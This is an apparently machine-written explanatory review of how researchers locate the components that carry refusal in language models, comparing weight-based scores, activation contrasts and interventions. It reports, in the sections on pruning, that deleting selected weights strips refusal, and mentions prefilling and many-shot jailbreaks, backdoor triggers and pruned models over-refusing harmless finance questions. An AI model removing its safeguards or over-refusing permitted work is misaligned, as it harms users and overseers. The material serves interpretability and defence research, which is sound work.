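# When weight analysis and activation contrast disagree about which parts of a language model carry its safety behaviour

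## The two methods and the ways they can disagree

Localization is the attempt to identify which components of a neural network are responsible for a behaviour. The safety behaviour that researchers study most in language models is refusal, which means declining a harmful request, and they look for its components in two main ways. Static weight analysis scores components using the model's weights, the numbers stored in it, without running the model. Activation contrast runs the model and scores components by how much their activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, or between a safety-trained model and the same model before safety training. The two methods often return different lists, and a high score from either is only a reason to suspect a component. To show that refusal depends on it, researchers need an intervention, in which they alter the component and measure what the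 model then does.

### A model and its parts

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B) to predict the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the list at each token position as a shared channel, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), made up of many small units called neurons, works on each position separately.

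A simple neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 3 and −2, and a constant of −1. If a harmful request produces the inputs 1 and 0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. If a harmless request produces 0.5 and 1, the total is 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5, so the neuron outputs 0. Training sets the weights, which stay the same for both requests, while the output, or activation, is computed afresh each time. The model then multiplies the activation by further weights and adds the result to the residual stream, where it affects later layers. Neurons in working models have thousands of inputs and usually a more complicated output rule, but the same distinction between stored weights and computed activations applies.

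Each method uses only one side of that split. Weight analysis might score this neuron by the average size of its weights, which is 2.5. Activation contrast might score it by the difference between its activations on the two requests, which is 1. Suppose a second neuron has weights of 0.3 and −0.2, no constant, and inputs ten times larger. The harmful request gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the harmless one gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which becomes 0. Its weight score is 0.25, a tenth of the first neuron's, but its activation difference is 2, twice the first neuron's. Both scores are calculated correctly, yet they rank the neurons in opposite orders.

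The word "neuron" means different things in different papers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, mean a unit in the middle of an MLP, as above. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, mean one row of any weight matrix, including those in attention. The weights in a row together produce a single output number. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, apply the word to single entries of a matrix. "Component" is the safer general term because it covers anything in a model that one can both score and alter, from a single weight to a whole layer.

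### Safety training and refusal

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text to give it general ability, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some of them. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), this later stage largely shapes whether and when a model refuses. The model before that stage is the base model, and the one after safety training is the aligned model. Zong and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it explicitly rejects the request because of its harmful or unethical implications. They also track refusals of harmless requests and treat them as errors, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

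Refusing a request draws on a model's ordinary abilities. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five steps to commit a fraud. The model has to work out that the user wants instructions, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply. Damage to any of these abilities can stop the refusal, so a definition of safety components based only on that effect would include whatever lets the model understand English. A safety component is therefore defined as one whose alteration changes safety behaviour more than it changes the model's other abilities.

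### Two ways to nominate and one way to test

Static weight analysis in the strict sense uses no prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot bias it, but it also cannot show which inputs ever reach a component. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, estimate from an attention head's weights which operations the head carries out. Their estimates for 20 operations in six models correlated with what the heads did when the models ran. *Talking Heads* (2024) uses the term "static weight analysis" for reading the connections between attention heads off the weights, and it recovers a known circuit, a group of cooperating components, in this way. It also examines connections nobody had described, using causal experiments on the running model to find out what they were for.

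Unlike weight analysis, activation contrast measures a model as it runs. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes its two common forms, which compare an aligned model with its base model or harmful prompts with harmless ones. *SEAL* (2026), a recent example of the prompt comparison, subtracts a neuron's average activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones and flags the neurons that stand out, about 3% of the total. Chen and colleagues instead gave the same text to a model before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. These scores are still correlations. A neuron may respond to a harmful prompt because the prompt mentions weapons, and play no part in the refusal that follows.

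Some scores fall between the two methods. The literature often classes them as weight analysis, although they need inputs. Engineers originally devised the best known, SNIP and Wanda, for pruning, the removal of weights a network can do without. SNIP estimates how much the model's error on example answers would change if a weight were set to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the inputs that reach it. Wei and colleagues call their use of both "weight attribution", but both require a calibration dataset of prompts and responses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, likewise describe their study as one of weight space and leave activations to future work, although all four methods they tested require example data. Eswar and colleagues make a more useful distinction, labelling a score based on the size of the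 weights data-free and Wanda data-dependent.

The label matters when comparing two lists. On the harmful request, a Wanda-style score gives both invented neurons a 4, because the second neuron's larger inputs exactly offset its smaller weights. The "weight" score therefore includes part of what activation contrast measures. If a Wanda list and an activation list overlap, some of the overlap comes from what the two scores share, so it is weaker evidence than the same overlap with a strictly static list.

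Computing these scores doesn't involve changing the model. Intervention means changing the model and observing the result, so it is a third kind of evidence rather than a refinement of the other two. Its basic forms are ablation, which silences a component, and patching, which replaces a component's activity with activity from another run. In models without safety training, Chen and colleagues patched about 20,000 top-ranked neurons, 3% to 6% of the total depending on the model, with activations from the safety-trained versions. This recovered over 90% of the trained models' safety, while patching the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no such effect.

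*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the number of nominated neurons can exceed the number confirmed. In each of ten models that accept both images and text, the researchers used a screen based on activity to cut roughly a million neurons to between 1,800 and 2,300 candidates. They then patched candidates in order of rank and compared the effect of each with that of 300 control neurons. For text, they confirmed between 48 and 130 neurons per model. Most candidates therefore remained unconfirmed, but they did not all necessarily fail, since the patching budget was fixed and lower-ranked candidates could go untested.

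Copying weights from one model to another is an intervention rather than weight analysis, because it changes the model and measures the effect on its behaviour. Zong and colleagues copied weights from an aligned model into its base model and counted refusals on 30 harmful prompts that the base model had answered. In one pair of models, copying all the MLP weights produced 19 refusals on one benchmark, and copying all the attention weights produced 5. These results give evidence about where transferable refusal is stored, but much less about how the model computes a refusal step by step.

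Intervening on a model may not settle which of two competing lists of components is right. Eswar and colleagues set selected rows to zero to make models refuse more, and found that two selection methods could each do this with largely different rows. A successful test can therefore show that a set of components is enough to produce an effect without showing that it is the only such set.

### The four cells

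Suppose each method selects 100 of a model's 1,000 neurons, and the two selections share 30 neurons. Every neuron then falls into one of four cells.

| | On the activation list | Not on the activation list |
|---|---|---|
| **On the weight list** | Agreed: 30 | Weight-only: 70 |
| **Not on the weight list** | Activation-only: 70 | Neither: 830 |

Components that both methods identify need an intervention as much as disputed ones do, because both methods can be wrong in the same way. A component with influential weights that also behaves differently on harmful requests is a plausible candidate for carrying safety behaviour. But some components are active and influential in almost everything the model does, and these can score highly on both methods. Wei and colleagues found that removing the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed the model's safety but also badly damaged its general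 ability.

A component flagged only by weight analysis may have large weights that little input reaches, so its score reflects the size of those weights and not any role in safety. It may also be equally active on every prompt, so subtraction cancels its activity even if the model would stop refusing without it. Or it may serve a kind of harm that the test prompts left out, in which case both methods would flag it if the prompts covered more kinds of harm.

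Activation-only components may respond to harm without contributing to refusal. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that base models with no safety training separate harmful from harmless prompts internally almost as well as their aligned versions do. Much of the difference in activity must therefore come from pretraining. Wei and colleagues found that the activity of many individual attention heads predicted very well whether an instruction was harmful, yet removing the best predictors was a poor way to remove refusal while sparing other abilities.

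An activation-only neuron may also be passing on a signal that arose elsewhere. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that a neuron works at one token position and cannot compare tokens, so it cannot by itself detect which word of a prompt is harmful. Any safety signal in it must therefore build on one already in the residual stream. Such a neuron can differ sharply between prompts, or between a base model and an aligned one, only because its inputs differ, though it may also strengthen the signal it passes on. Some activation-only components are real safety components with small weights, like the second invented neuron.

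The cell for components on neither list is the largest and gets the least attention. Most of these components are presumably irrelevant to refusal, but some may be backups, which do little until another component fails. When Li, Zhang and colleagues silenced the neurons they had confirmed and searched again, they found new ones. The first round had found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total, depending on the model. Both methods can miss a backup, so a component may matter to refusal even when both lists omit it.

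### What turns on the answer

The disagreement matters most in practice during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task and can weaken its refusals. One proposed defence is to freeze the safety components so that fine-tuning cannot change them. *NeST* (2026) does the reverse, training only the selected safety neurons and freezing everything else, to strengthen refusal. In both cases, the choice between the two methods' lists determines which weights change. If a neuron found only by activation contrast merely relays a signal from earlier layers, freezing it protects very little.

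Freezing may not protect a safety behaviour even when the list of parts to freeze is well supported. Li, Su and colleagues note that some groups report that freezing preserves safety, while Wei and colleagues report that it does not stop the damage. Lee and colleagues found that freezing the layers they had located helped when the training data contained only a few harmful examples, but failed when it contained more. The parts of a model where a behaviour can be restored may differ from those where it can be defended.

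A component doesn't have to cause refusal to be useful for monitoring. Its activity only has to reliably predict whether a response will be harmful. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of their safety neurons to make this prediction before the model wrote anything. Components found only by activation contrast are acceptable for this purpose, but a component found only by weight analysis is useless if its activity never varies. Claims about how the model works require the strongest evidence. Saying that certain neurons "implement" refusal is a causal claim, and neither method's list of components supports it without an intervention.

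There is no established standard for how much agreement between the two methods, or what mix of agreement and experiment, counts as converging evidence. Li, Su and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on what a safety region is or how finely to define one. They propose that altering a region should change safety behaviour, that other abilities should survive the alteration, and that different safety datasets should lead to the same region. The last criterion concerns the consistency of a single method. Barez and colleagues describe the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem throughout the study of model internals. They propose five dimensions for judging a claim, among them stability and whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour. Both sets of criteria are sensible, but neither establishes what to conclude when weight scores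 and activation scores point to different components.

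## Scoring components from the weights

Some weight scores can be computed from the model's weights alone, while others also require a second model for comparison, or prompts and answers to run through the model.

### Weight magnitude

The simplest score for a weight is its absolute value, |w|. It comes from pruning, where engineers delete the smallest weights. *Wanda++* (2025) states the assumption behind this practice, that larger weights have more influence when their inputs are of similar size.

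In large language models, the inputs to different weights often differ enormously in size. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier finding that in models above about 6 billion parameters, a few positions in the activations take values around 100 times larger than the rest. Scoring weights by magnitude ignores these differences. Deleting half the weights in Meta's LLaMA-7B by magnitude cut its average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9%. The larger LLaMA-2-70B lost less, falling from 67.1% to 60.9%. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the method as effective on smaller networks and poor on large ones.

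A more basic problem is that ranking components by magnitude uses no information about the behaviour, so the ranking is the same whether one is looking for refusal, arithmetic or French grammar. Magnitude is therefore more useful as something to control for than as evidence about safety.

### The difference that training made

Comparing an aligned model with its base model relates the weights to the safety behaviour, at least indirectly. Researchers subtract each base weight from the matching aligned weight, ΔW = W(aligned) − W(base), and treat large changes as signs of what the training taught. This requires a copy of the base model but no prompts.

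Single weights are a poor unit for reading such changes, because training tends to shift many weights together. Singular value decomposition (SVD) picks out the joint shifts. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

| | Base weights | Aligned weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | 1, 2 | 4, 1.6 | 3, −0.4 |
| **Output 2** | 0, 1 | 4, 1.3 | 4, 0.3 |

After training, each unit of the first input adds an extra (3, 4) to the two outputs. That change has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. Each unit of the second input adds an extra (−0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. The two changes are at right angles, because 3 × (−0.4) + 4 × 0.3 = 0.

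SVD splits any matrix into parts. Each part responds to one input direction and adds to one output direction, with a strength called the singular value, and the directions of different parts are at right angles. Here the singular values are 5 and 0.5, so the first part carries 25/25.25, or 99%, of the squared size of the change. Its output direction is (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) scaled to length 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, each part in this example responds to a single input, but in a real layer a direction usually mixes thousands of inputs.

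In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, then measured how closely a running model's activations lined up with them. They flagged an input if this measurement fell outside the range seen in ordinary conversations. They tested the method on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the triggered responses, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, it flagged two-thirds, probably because the trigger words were also common in the ordinary conversations.

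The alarm uses activations, but the directions come from the weights alone, so finding them requires no examples of the behaviour. This helps when a behaviour is rare, or when a researcher is looking for an unknown trigger and has no triggered examples. In one backdoored model, a standard activation method separated triggered from untriggered prompts when it had 313 triggered examples, but not when it had 10. One of the weight-derived directions separated them cleanly.

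Subtracting the base weights made detection much more reliable. With subtraction, the method flagged at least 99% of triggered responses in each of five models that shared one type of backdoor training. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD directly to the backdoored models' weights, detection was still perfect on two of the five, but fell to 45% and 43% on two others and to 7% on the last. The 7% is no better than chance, since the method also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect interference from the random initial weights. A single model's weights can evidently hold the signal, but a user with no base model to subtract would not know whether detection would work on their model.

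When a weight difference fails, it is typically because it includes everything the training changed. Zhong and Raghunathan also compared Llama-3.1-8B with its base model and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that most strongly matched each direction. Refusal came up in 5.5% of the summaries and "multilingual" in 47%. These summaries are rough, but they suggest most of the change had little to do with safety.

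Identifying components from a direction also requires dividing it among rows. The direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, involves both outputs almost equally, so a cutoff can keep one row and drop another that changed nearly as much.

### Reading a head's function from its parameters

Magnitude and weight differences measure how big something is. MAPS, the method of Elhelo and Geva, instead estimates what an attention head does. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and others determine what it then adds to the residual stream. MAPS uses only the second group, multiplied together into one matrix H, and computes

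M = E × H × U.

E holds the vector that represents each token as it enters the model, and U converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The row of M for "France" therefore shows how much the head would raise the score of each token if it attended to "France".

To test a head for a particular operation, such as naming a country's capital, Elhelo and Geva collect word pairs that express it. The head's score is the share of pairs in which the right answer is among the top 10 entries in the first word's row for most models, or the top 25 for Llama-3.1. A head that puts the correct capital in the top 10 for 12 of 20 countries scores 0.6. They count a head as performing the operation if it scores at least 0.15.

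The scores were checked by running Llama-3.1-8B on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recording what each head promoted. When each head could attend only to the word in question, the static scores correlated with measured behaviour at 0.71 to 0.95 for 16 of 19 operations. The weakest correlation was 0.44, for matching a work to its location. Letting the heads attend to the rest of the prompt made little difference for most operations, but for naming a word's last letter the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Some heads apparently perform different operations in different contexts, which a fixed score cannot capture.

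The causal test silenced up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for an operation. In Pythia-12B, an open model built for research, this cut accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to 0% but barely changed accuracy on unrelated tasks. Silencing the same number of random heads left accuracy at naming capitals at 95%. The effect was less specific for other operations. Silencing the heads for forming comparatives ("fast" to "faster") cut accuracy from 91% to 20%, but accuracy on unrelated tasks also fell, from 92% to 63%. In the Llama-3.1 models the drops were often smaller, though for 9 of 11 operations they exceeded those in the comparison conditions.

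Earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2, an older and smaller model, performed particular tasks and found heads that copy names or supply capitals. MAPS identified all of those heads, plus 25 more in GPT-2 small and 46 more in GPT-2 medium that carry out similar operations. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the extra heads may be inactive in those tasks but active in related ones. In a comparison restricted to the original tasks, the extra heads would be weight-only components, and the disagreement would result from the choice of tasks rather than a mistake by either method.

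MAPS is difficult to extend to refusal. None of the 20 operations concerns safety, and MAPS can represent only what word pairs can express. Mapping a country to its capital fits that format, but mapping a harmful request to a refusal depends on the meaning of a whole sentence. MAPS also covers early layers poorly, perhaps because the model is not yet working in terms of output words there.

### Adding the inputs: Wanda

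Wanda corrects magnitude for the size of the input:

score = |w| × ‖x‖.

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values that the input takes across all tokens in the calibration data. For example, a row might have weights of 2 and 0.5. Over three tokens, the first weight's input is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so its ‖x‖ is 0.3. The second weight's input is 4, 4 and 7, so its ‖x‖ is 9. Magnitude ranks the first weight higher, but Wanda ranks the second higher, because their scores are 0.6 and 4.5.

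Sun and colleagues estimated the input sizes from 128 passages of web text. When they deleted the half of LLaMA-7B's weights with the lowest Wanda scores, average accuracy fell to 54.2%, compared with 46.9% when they used magnitude instead. This shows that the inputs contain information about importance that the weights lack. In LLaMA-2-70B, deleting half the weights by Wanda score left accuracy almost unchanged, at 67.0%.

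Sun and colleagues also found that Wanda prunes better when it compares each weight only with others in the same row, so that every row loses the same share of its weights. This can mislead anyone using the scores to locate a behaviour. A list of the top 5% of weights in each row will look evenly spread across the model even if refusal depends on only a few rows.

The score also estimates only how much removing a weight would change the immediate output of its matrix, and that output may not affect whether the model refuses. *Wanda++* cites evidence that adding gradients, which trace effects through to the final answer, improves the score.

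### Adding the answer: SNIP

SNIP uses such a gradient. It starts from the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to a chosen answer. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying the two estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero:

score = |w × gradient|, averaged over the calibration examples.

Suppose the chosen answer is a refusal and a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.4. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, so the loss should rise by about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, making the refusal less likely. SNIP gives the weight a score of 0.2. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of +0.4 also scores 0.2, although removing it should make the refusal more likely.

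The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as the weight is reduced to zero, which is most likely to hold for small weights. If the loss is flat around a weight's current value, the weight scores close to zero even if deleting it would do serious damage. SNIP also scores each weight as though it were the only one removed, so two weights that can substitute for each other may both score low, although removing both would end the behaviour.

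### Subtracting general ability

To separate refusal from the general abilities it draws on, Wei and colleagues scored every weight twice. Their safety data paired 420 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with refusals by Llama2-7B-chat. Their general data came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and responses, after they had filtered out anything related to safety. They kept

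S(p, q) = (top q% on safety) − (top p% on general ability),

where the minus sign means removing from the first list anything that is also on the second. If a row has 100 weights, and the top five for each purpose have three in common, two weights remain.

Without the subtraction, deleting the top-scoring safety weights lowered the model's average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly the level expected from guessing on that mix of two-choice and four-choice questions. With the subtraction, deleting fewer than 3% of the weights made the model comply with almost every harmful request in three kinds of test, while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

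That result needs two qualifications. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a set of refusal phrases, so gibberish would also have counted. They also tried many values of p and q and judged them by how the pruned models behaved, so their final list depends partly on evidence from interventions. This makes the list stronger evidence about refusal but less suitable as an independent weight-based list to compare with an activation-based one.

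The subtraction can also cause disagreements, because it discards any weight that matters for both refusal and general ability, however much refusal depends on it. Wei and colleagues found more of this overlap in attention layers than in MLP layers, so their method is likely to understate the role of attention. If an activation contrast identifies an attention component that is missing from their list, the subtraction may have removed it.

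### Weights that support harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, turned the method round and looked for the weights that let a model write a harmful answer once its refusal has failed. They collected 412 harmful answers from copies of each model whose refusals they had disabled, and calculated

score = w × gradient,

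without discarding the sign. In the example above, 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2. A negative score means that removing the weight should make the harmful answer less likely, so only weights with negative scores were candidates for deletion. For general ability they kept the unsigned SNIP score, in order to protect any weight with a strong influence in either direction. They then took the set difference as before, choosing p and q on 100 further requests.

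The researchers deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The hardest test combined two jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The researchers removed the weights responsible for refusal and also wrote the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. The intact Llama model averaged 0.79. Pruning reduced that score by 82% when accuracy on factual questions was allowed to fall by up to 5 percentage points, and by 97% when the limit was 10. Within the 5-point limit, the two Qwen models' scores fell by 95% and 91%. These results probably overstate the method's effect a little, because the researchers used the same requests to choose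 p and q.

Pruning mostly worked well on other requests and attacks, but its effect varied. When the researchers combined translated requests with a role-playing instruction, pruning reduced harmfulness by over 99% in all three models. Another attack fills the prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies. Against the longest version, pruning reduced harmfulness by over 90% in the Qwen models but by only 44% in Llama. With 16 exchanges, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher for harmfulness than the intact one.

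The deleted weights contributed to more than one type of harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues scored weights using requests from a single category, such as malware, and excluded any request that also belonged to the category they meant to test. Deleting the weights selected this way still substantially reduced harmful answers about violence, hate speech and adult content. The weights selected for different harm categories overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with those selected for trivia questions.

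Three controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. In the first, the researchers deleted random weights, matching the number taken from each matrix and the distribution of magnitudes. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed, which rules out the quantity and size of the deleted weights as the explanation. In the second, they kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next group down. Harmfulness fell by less than when they deleted the top group, and the difference was small in Llama and large in the Qwen models. The score therefore places the most important weights near the top but does not mark a sharp boundary, so a list based on it depends heavily on the cutoff. In the third, they applied the method to factual knowledge. Factual accuracy and harmful output fell together, which shows that the method does not isolate every ability it is applied to.

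Pruning made some ordinary behaviour worse. Instruction following declined the most, and the pruned models became more cautious about topics close to those they had learned to refuse. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models usually answered these questions but often apologised first.

Orgad and colleagues claim that these weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. A model that kept only these weights would produce nothing usable, because writing any answer also takes general language ability. And they are necessary only in the model as it stands. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so either other weights can produce them or the model can relearn them.

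The study's results on refusal give a reason for caution when comparing lists of weights. Applying the signed score to refusals did not remove them properly, so the researchers instead deleted the weights with the most positive scores on harmful answers, which were the weights that held such answers back. This reduced refusal about as well as the method of Wei and colleagues, which deletes roughly 2,600 times as many weights. In Llama, the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%.

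What the 0.02% overlap means depends on its denominator, because the two sets differ so much in size. If it is the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger, the two have almost nothing in common. Elsewhere the study divides the number of shared weights by the total number of distinct weights in the two sets. By that measure, the overlap would be only 1 in 2,600, or about 0.04%, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. An overlap of 0.02% would then mean that it contained about half.

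### Joining weights to activations

Some newer methods are meant to describe weights and activations in the same terms. One uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work from the weights instead. Each feature has one set of weights that reads from the residual stream and another that writes to it. Multiplying the first set by the model's input vocabulary shows which tokens should activate the feature, and multiplying the second by the output vocabulary shows which tokens the feature should promote.

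In Google's Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. Features that recognised particular input words were common in the early layers but soon disappeared. Liu and Deng switched off 100 word-promoting features per layer in each of two models. As a control for each, they switched off a feature in the same layer that was active at the same position and had an output of matching size, but promoted no coherent group of words. Switching off the word-promoting feature had the larger effect on its predicted word in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

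This is good evidence that the weights show what a feature does when it is active. But the method still partly depends on activations, because training a sparse autoencoder requires many of them. The test also used the prompt that activated each feature most strongly, so it doesn't show how often the feature has any such effect in ordinary use. About three-quarters of Gemma's features did not meet the standard for a coherent group of words, so reading off a vocabulary leaves most of them unexplained.

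Parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix into simpler parts, as SVD does, but there are many ways to split a matrix. The difference matrix in the earlier example splits into parts with strengths 5 and 0.5, but it is also the sum of its two rows taken separately, and the matrix alone doesn't show which split matches how the model works. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to choose a split. They learn a set of features and a set of weight parts together and tie each part to one feature, so that a part contributes only at tokens where its feature is active. They train the parts to reproduce the matrix's real output and the features to reproduce the model's activations.

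Cao and colleagues tested whether the parts were meaningful by showing an AI judge four examples in which a part was active and one from a different part, and asking it to pick the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, the judge succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 20%, the rate expected by chance, for an earlier method that lacked this link to activations. The method also recovered known steps in how GPT-2 works out which of two people a sentence refers to. Each result of this kind ties a weight part to the occasions when the model uses it, so the part comes with evidence from both weights and activations. However, the weight evidence can then no longer serve as an independent check on the activation evidence.

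### Whether the model uses the component

Every static score has the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues set out to remove, because weights alone cannot show which inputs reach a component. MAPS, for example, leaves out the weights that control which tokens a head attends to, so a head could score perfectly for an operation and never attend to a word the operation applies to.

Data-dependent scores fill this gap only for their calibration data, and small changes to that data can affect which weights score highly. Orgad and colleagues got much better results when they removed the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. They suspect that the markers lead the score to pick out weights that process formatting. Wei and colleagues based their Wanda scores only on activity while the model was writing its response. A weight that helps to recognise a harmful request as the model reads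 it, but contributes little afterwards, would score low, but an activation contrast taken at the end of the request could rank the same component near the top.

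## Scoring components from activations

An activation contrast compares two sets of activations from the same component, recorded either on harmful and harmless prompts (a prompt contrast) or in the model before and after safety training (a model contrast).

### Harmful against harmless prompts

A researcher runs the model on both sets of prompts and records each neuron's activation. Most studies record it at or near the last token, because by then attention has had the chance to bring in information from the whole prompt. The simplest score is the mean difference:

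Δ = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts).

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, apply the same subtraction to all the numbers in a layer's residual stream, which gives a direction instead of a score for one neuron. They tried several layers and token positions and kept the direction that changed refusals most. In Gemma 2 2B, that direction came from layer 15 and the last token, and in Qwen 3 8B, from layer 20 and the eighth token from the end. A component's score can therefore depend on where in the prompt one measures it.

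The mean difference has no natural cutoff. *SEAL* supplies one by comparing each neuron with the others in its module:

z = (|Δ| − μ) / σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of |Δ| across the module, and the method selects a neuron if z is above 2. If μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.2, the difference must exceed 0.7 in either direction, so a neuron that is less active on harmful prompts can qualify too. Because the cutoff is relative, it would usually select some neurons even in a model not trained to refuse.

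A large mean difference can also come from a single prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 100 on one of 100 harmful prompts and 0 on all other prompts. Its mean difference is 1, the same as for a neuron whose activation is about 1 on every harmful prompt and about 0 on every harmless one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) addresses this with Cohen's d, which divides the mean difference by the spread of the neuron's activations across prompts. The erratic neuron has a d of 0.14. If the steady neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 0.5, its d is 2, well above the paper's threshold of 1. However, the final list still includes neurons that pass on mean difference alone, so Cohen's d adds steady neurons without removing erratic ones.

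*Tripwire* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) uses a significance test instead. It runs 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and estimates, for each neuron, how easily chance could produce the gap between its average activations on the two sets. It then corrects for the number of neurons tested, so that on average no more than 5% of those that pass should be false positives. The filter removes few neurons, because almost all of them respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. A false positive here is a neuron whose average activation is really the same for both sets, so a true positive may still have nothing to do with safety.

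To shorten the list, Zhao, Li and colleagues add a third set of 200 exam questions and calculate

ρ = (exam average − harmless average) / (harmful average − harmless average).

A neuron that averages 1 on harmless prompts, 3 on harmful ones and 2.5 on exam questions has a ρ of 0.75. The researchers drop it because their limit is 0.5 and the neuron seems to respond to demanding text in general. They rank the remaining neurons by how reliably harmful prompts activate them more than harmless ones, and keep a fixed number from the top of the ranking. In Qwen2.5-7B they keep up to 2,500, or 0.23% of the neurons. Because they choose this number themselves, it doesn't show how many safety neurons the model has.

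*NeST* scores all the neurons in a layer together. It trains a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then uses each neuron's weight in the classifier as its score. Zhao, Li and colleagues object to scores of this kind because a layer has far more neurons than there are prompts, so many different sets of weights classify the prompts equally well. If the activations of two neurons always rise and fall together, the classifier can put the weight on either one, so a neuron may score low only because the other received the weight.

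### Separating topic from refusal

None of these statistics can correct a poor choice of prompts. Suppose two harmful prompts ask how to build a bomb and how to poison a neighbour, and two harmless ones ask how to bake bread and how to plant tulips. The table gives the average activations of four invented neurons. In its last two columns, the harmless prompts instead ask how bomb squads make a bomb safe and how hospitals treat poisoning.

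| What the neuron responds to | Harmful prompts | Bread and tulips | Difference | Bomb squads and hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests the model refuses** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Dangerous topics** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Household tasks** | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Any text** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The topic neuron scores as high as the refusal neuron when the comparison prompts are about bread and tulips, and the household neuron scores almost as high in absolute value. Adding hundreds more prompts about baking and gardening would not separate the topic neuron from the refusal neuron. The questions about bomb squads and hospitals separate the two because they keep the topic and remove the harmful purpose. The topic neuron's difference then falls to 0, while the refusal neuron's stays at 4.

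Matching works only if the model answers the harmless prompt in each pair. If it wrongly refused the question about bomb squads, the refusal neuron would be active for both prompts and its score would shrink. Researchers therefore need to check the model's responses as well as the wording of the prompts. Even with perfect pairs, the contrast still picks out any neuron that recognises harmful intent without contributing to the refusal.

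Many studies do not match their harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. *SEAL* takes harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless ones from two general-purpose collections. Cheng and colleagues likewise compare harmful benchmarks with random everyday instructions. The collections differ in subject and probably in style, so some of the resulting scores must reflect those differences.

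In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a classifier trained on activations from Gemma-3-4b-it scored 99.6% on prompts like those in its training data, but only 29.5% on HarmBench. It had apparently learned features of its training data that did not carry over to other harmful requests.

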